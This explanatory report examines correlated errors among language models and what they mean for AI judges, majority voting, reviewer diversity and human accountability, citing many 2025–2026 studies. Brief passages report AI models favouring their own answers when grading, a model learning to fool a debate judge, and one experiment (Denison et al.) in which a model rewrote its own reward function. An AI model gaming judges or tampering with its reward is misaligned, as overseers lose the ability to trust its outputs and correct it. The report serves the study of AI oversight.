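Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used answers from 71 models to about 14,000 questions on HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard, and from 349 models to about 12,000 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. On HELM, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had more options, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

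Models from the same company agreed more often than others, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the tests rather than the models. Exam writers try to make wrong options tempting, so people who get a question wrong probably also tend to choose the same option. Errors in the answer key would also make good models appear to share a mistake when they had all answered correctly.

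A majority vote can't fix a mistake that most of the voters share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models in which the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote count didn't show which one.

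### Models that grade themselves and their relatives

If a judge and the model it is grading have learned the same falsehood, the judge will mark a wrong answer as right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. They measured how similar the models were with a multiple-choice version of the same questions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%.

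Models also favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with authorship hidden. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed it, and all eight favored their own. Revealing authorship reduced this preference slightly, by 0.09 positions. Hiding authorship is therefore not enough to make a model a neutral judge of its own work.

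A model that writes what it takes to be a good answer will tend to approve of that answer later for the same reasons, even if it doesn't recognize the writing as its own.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that some earlier studies exaggerated the problem. A judge that can't answer a question may choose between two answers almost at random, and will then sometimes pick its own wrong one. To allow for this, the researchers compared how readily a judge chose its own wrong answer with how readily it chose another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Only about half of the earlier results stayed statistically significant after this correction.

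Weak judgement may also inflate the medical result, because a judge that ranks almost at random will place its own poor answers near the middle, higher than a good judge would. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a stricter comparison, using only wrong answers to questions about medical images. The comparison accounted for how lenient each model was in general and how readily other models accepted its errors. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models.

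### The effective number of checkers

The earlier formula for removing errors handled shared mistakes by treating some errors as invisible to everyone. Statisticians also have a way to express how many independent checkers a group is worth. Let *n* be the number of checkers and *ρ* (rho) the average correlation between their errors. If their errors are unrelated, *ρ* is 0, and if they are always wrong about the same things, it is 1. The effective number is

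n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five checkers with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Suppose a checker scores 1 for a wrong judgement and 0 for a right one, and *v* is the variance of that score. If the checkers are independent, the share of them who are wrong has variance v/n. If their errors are correlated, each pair of checkers adds to the variance, which becomes v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number is the number of independent checkers that would give the same variance.

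However many checkers there are, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ:

| Checkers | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Even a weak correlation among voters matters in a large group. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth only about ten independent ones.

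The middle column uses a correlation that Kohli measured among nine models from seven companies in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%), and when all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. On a second set of sentences, the majority vote was 6.5 percentage points less accurate than the best model.

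Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors, because pairs from the same company made only slightly more similar errors than pairs from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

Kohli estimates that a group of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same tasks. This comparison is weak. It used ten labels drawn at random for each pair of sentences, so it could not detect mistakes that particular people make repeatedly. It also counted the majority's label as the right answer, which gave people an advantage.

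An average correlation also doesn't determine how often all the checkers fail at once. Suppose three checkers are each wrong about half of the items. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong about one item in eight. Now suppose all three are wrong about a quarter of the items, and exactly one is wrong about each remaining item, with each checker wrong about a third of those. Any two are still both wrong about a quarter of the items, just as independent checkers would be. The correlation is therefore zero, and by the formula they count as three full checkers, yet all three fail together twice as often as independent checkers would.

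*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and finds a gap of this kind in real models. All 67 models tested missed the same 17 of 330 math problems (5.2%), while an estimate based on their average correlation predicted 2.1%. The question format also mattered. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model always chose the right option, but when Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, every model failed the same ten questions. With many models and only a few options, at least one will often be right by luck, which may also explain part of the 98.4% in the test on Colombian law.

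### When a different checker helps

Combining systems can still find many more errors, as it did in Litvak's test with psychology papers. The gain could come from the second system knowing different things or from it being a better reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of Claude's work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

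Chen found that a group of three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the best of them by about 2.7 percentage points. When the models differed in quality, the weaker ones often outvoted the stronger. On a set of hard questions, a vote among three models was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the best of the three alone.

Changing the method of checking may help more than changing the model, as it did when Ozaki combined a language model with a simple program. *Theoria* (2026) compares three methods of checking written reasoning. At least one made a mistake on 15 problems, but on 13 of these at least one other was right. According to *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human reviewers and AI systems commented on largely different paragraphs of the same papers. This suggests they look for different things, though it doesn't show whose comments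 were correct.

These gains don't contradict the poor results of voting, because a reviewer who finds an error doesn't need a majority to agree. If one reviewer out of five notices that a table contradicts the text, the author can check the table. But somebody has to confirm each finding, since combining reviewers also combines their false alarms. Variety among checkers is much less useful when nobody can tell which one is right, as in the legal test.

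### People share errors too

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, looked for shared errors in three large sets of human judgements. In one, 6,608 people forecast the answers to 497 questions for the Good Judgment Project. Groups of three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The figure was the same for people who judged which emotion an actor was expressing in a video clip. Professional economists also seem to share errors. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found that the average of their forecasts was only moderately better than the individual forecasts.

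In the forecasting data, shared errors may come more from seeing other people's forecasts than from having the same training. Two forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were both wrong 15% more often than two from different teams. Pairs with the same training shared no more errors than pairs with different training. Forecasters may not have been assigned to teams at random, but the result fits the memory experiments, in which hearing from others spread mistakes.

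Beaumaster and Schrater also had copies of a model infer which of two signalling conventions each player was using in the card game Hanabi. Where the models had some evidence to go on, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. The chance that three copies were all wrong fell much less, from 16% for GPT-5.4-mini to 9% for Opus. It would have been about 0.15% for Opus if the copies' errors had been independent, but they shared most of their errors.

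These figures don't show that models share errors more than people do. When errors are rare, even a few shared ones are many times more than we would expect if errors were independent. People labelling images seldom make mistakes, but three of them were all wrong 39 times as often as independence predicts.

### Hardwig on trust

Independent checkers still have to do the checking. Hardwig's earlier article left open what scientists rely on when they can't check a colleague's results. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he answers that they rely on the colleague's character. A trustworthy scientist is honest, competent and careful, and knows the limits of their knowledge. Hardwig concludes that someone who refuses to trust others can't have the best evidence for many beliefs.

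Hardwig thinks scientists' character matters even though those who invent data risk their jobs and reputations. He agrees that these penalties encourage honesty but doesn't think they are enough, since scientists rarely repeat one another's experiments and can't count on catching fraud. Better institutions can reduce the need for good character but can't remove it.

Fear of consequences can also make judgement worse. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the psychological research and found that people thought more carefully when they knew in advance that they would have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. When they knew the audience's views, they tended to move towards those views, much as a sycophantic model does. An accountable checker is therefore most useful if the person who imposes the consequences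 cares about accuracy.

### Penalties for passing on AI errors

Courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that AI invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted nonexistent decisions from ChatGPT and stood by them when questioned. The judge held the lawyers responsible for checking what they filed, but did not object to the use of AI itself. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers, so she publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case, although only one had used ChatGPT.

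Under a 2023 policy, the preprint site arXiv also holds authors responsible for everything in their papers, however they produced it, and doesn't let them list an AI tool as an author. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to produce.

In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML penalized reviewers for using language models after agreeing not to, whether or not their reviews contained errors. According to Baumann and colleagues, authors could choose whether their reviewers were allowed to use language models. The organizers put hidden markers in the PDFs to detect AI use and found that about 1% of all reviews broke the rule against it. The conference rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2% of all submissions. Baumann and colleagues consider such a rule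 impossible to enforce.

It is hard to tell how well penalties deter people, because so many errors have no consequences, including nearly all the fabricated references that Topaz's team found. The number of papers with such references is growing, which shows that putting authors' names on a paper doesn't ensure that they check it, though reliable enforcement might still work.

### The case for a checker with something to lose

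*Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI system can't replace an accountable human checker, however accurate it is. In its account, we can't see into other people's minds, so trust between people must rest on how groups and individuals react to bad behavior. Groups notice, remember and punish it, and individuals feel guilt and fear exclusion. These reactions work even where no written rule applies. An AI system has only written rules and its training, so the essay concludes that nothing else restrains it when those fail.

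One objection is that developers can give a model something to lose by reducing its reward during training. The essay replies that a reward is a number somebody designed, while the human reactions evolved because people needed one another to survive. The essay presents this as a hypothesis and a reason not to trust AI now, not as proof that nobody ever could.

Some evidence supports the part of the argument about people. The essay cites experiments by Fehr and Gächter in which people paid to punish those who didn't contribute to a group, although they gained nothing by it. Cooperation lasted when people could punish in this way and collapsed when they couldn't. Moreno, whose own name was on the article when he exposed Relotius, is an example closer to fact-checking.

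The argument is weaker when the task is to find factual errors. The experiments measured cooperation, not accuracy, and the essay accepts that we trust calculators, which have nothing to lose. Claude Code also became a much better reviewer of astrophysics papers when it received longer instructions, which gave it no stake in the result, though someone had to know what to put in them.

### Substitutes for a personal stake

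Other people think that the useful effects of accountability can be reproduced without fear or guilt. One way is to train models on outcomes that somebody has verified. Kalai and colleagues (2025), whom the essay also cites, argue that models guess partly because tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Suppose instead that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

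p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

Suppose errors are penalized so that answering has a positive expected score only when a model is more than 75% likely to be right. A model that maximizes its score will then answer only above that threshold, so a penalty for errors can encourage caution in a system that feels nothing. When developers correct a model this way, they also change every copy of it, whereas penalizing one human reviewer may teach the others little.

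The debate training experiment partly supports this position, since training with an answer key gave the highest accuracy. But it also showed how a model can learn to fool a judge when no key is available. The essay cites a more worrying experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), in which a model trained where mild cheating was rewarded went on to rewrite its own reward function. Training on outcomes works best where somebody can reliably determine the outcome, which is often difficult in fact-checking.

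A second substitute is a lasting track record. People's past accuracy helps predict their later errors. Beaumaster and Schrater ranked people by their accuracy on half of the items and tested them on the other half. In groups of three, all three members were wrong together less often when they came from the more accurate ranks, though the improvement was much smaller than if their errors had been independent. An AI system can build a record faster, because a developer can give it thousands of problems with known answers.

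But the record has to come from the version of the system that people are using. Litvak notes that companies update several of the models he tested without changing their names, and that the commercial reviewing services don't disclose a version. Such a service could lose the abilities that earned its reputation without its users knowing. A record of individual accuracy also doesn't show whether two good checkers tend to miss the same errors.

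Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose recording people's endorsements of an AI system's reasoning. In their example, a programming assistant sets out its reasons for a design, the evidence for them and the conditions under which they apply. A senior engineer approves or corrects them, and later users can see what she approved. Gutiérrez suggests keeping a log of AI systems' criticisms of one another in a form that nobody can secretly alter. Both ideas would make it easier to find out who had approved a mistake. Neither has yet been shown to reduce errors in practice, and a log has no consequences unless someone acts on it.

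The third substitute is a human signatory, who uses AI but answers for the result. Courts and arXiv already work this way. The signatory has a reputation to lose, and so has a reason to choose good tools and question their output. The arrangement also doesn't require anyone to decide whether a machine can be responsible.

AI can produce work much faster than a person can check it. A signatory who spent ten minutes on each of the AAAI conference's 22,977 AI reviews would need about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. Checking a random sample is more realistic. If 5% of the reviews contained a serious error, a signatory who carefully read 60 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such review. After finding one, the signatory could delay the release and investigate. But a clean sample would not show that any particular review outside it was correct,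 and an author harmed by a bad review would still need a way to challenge it.
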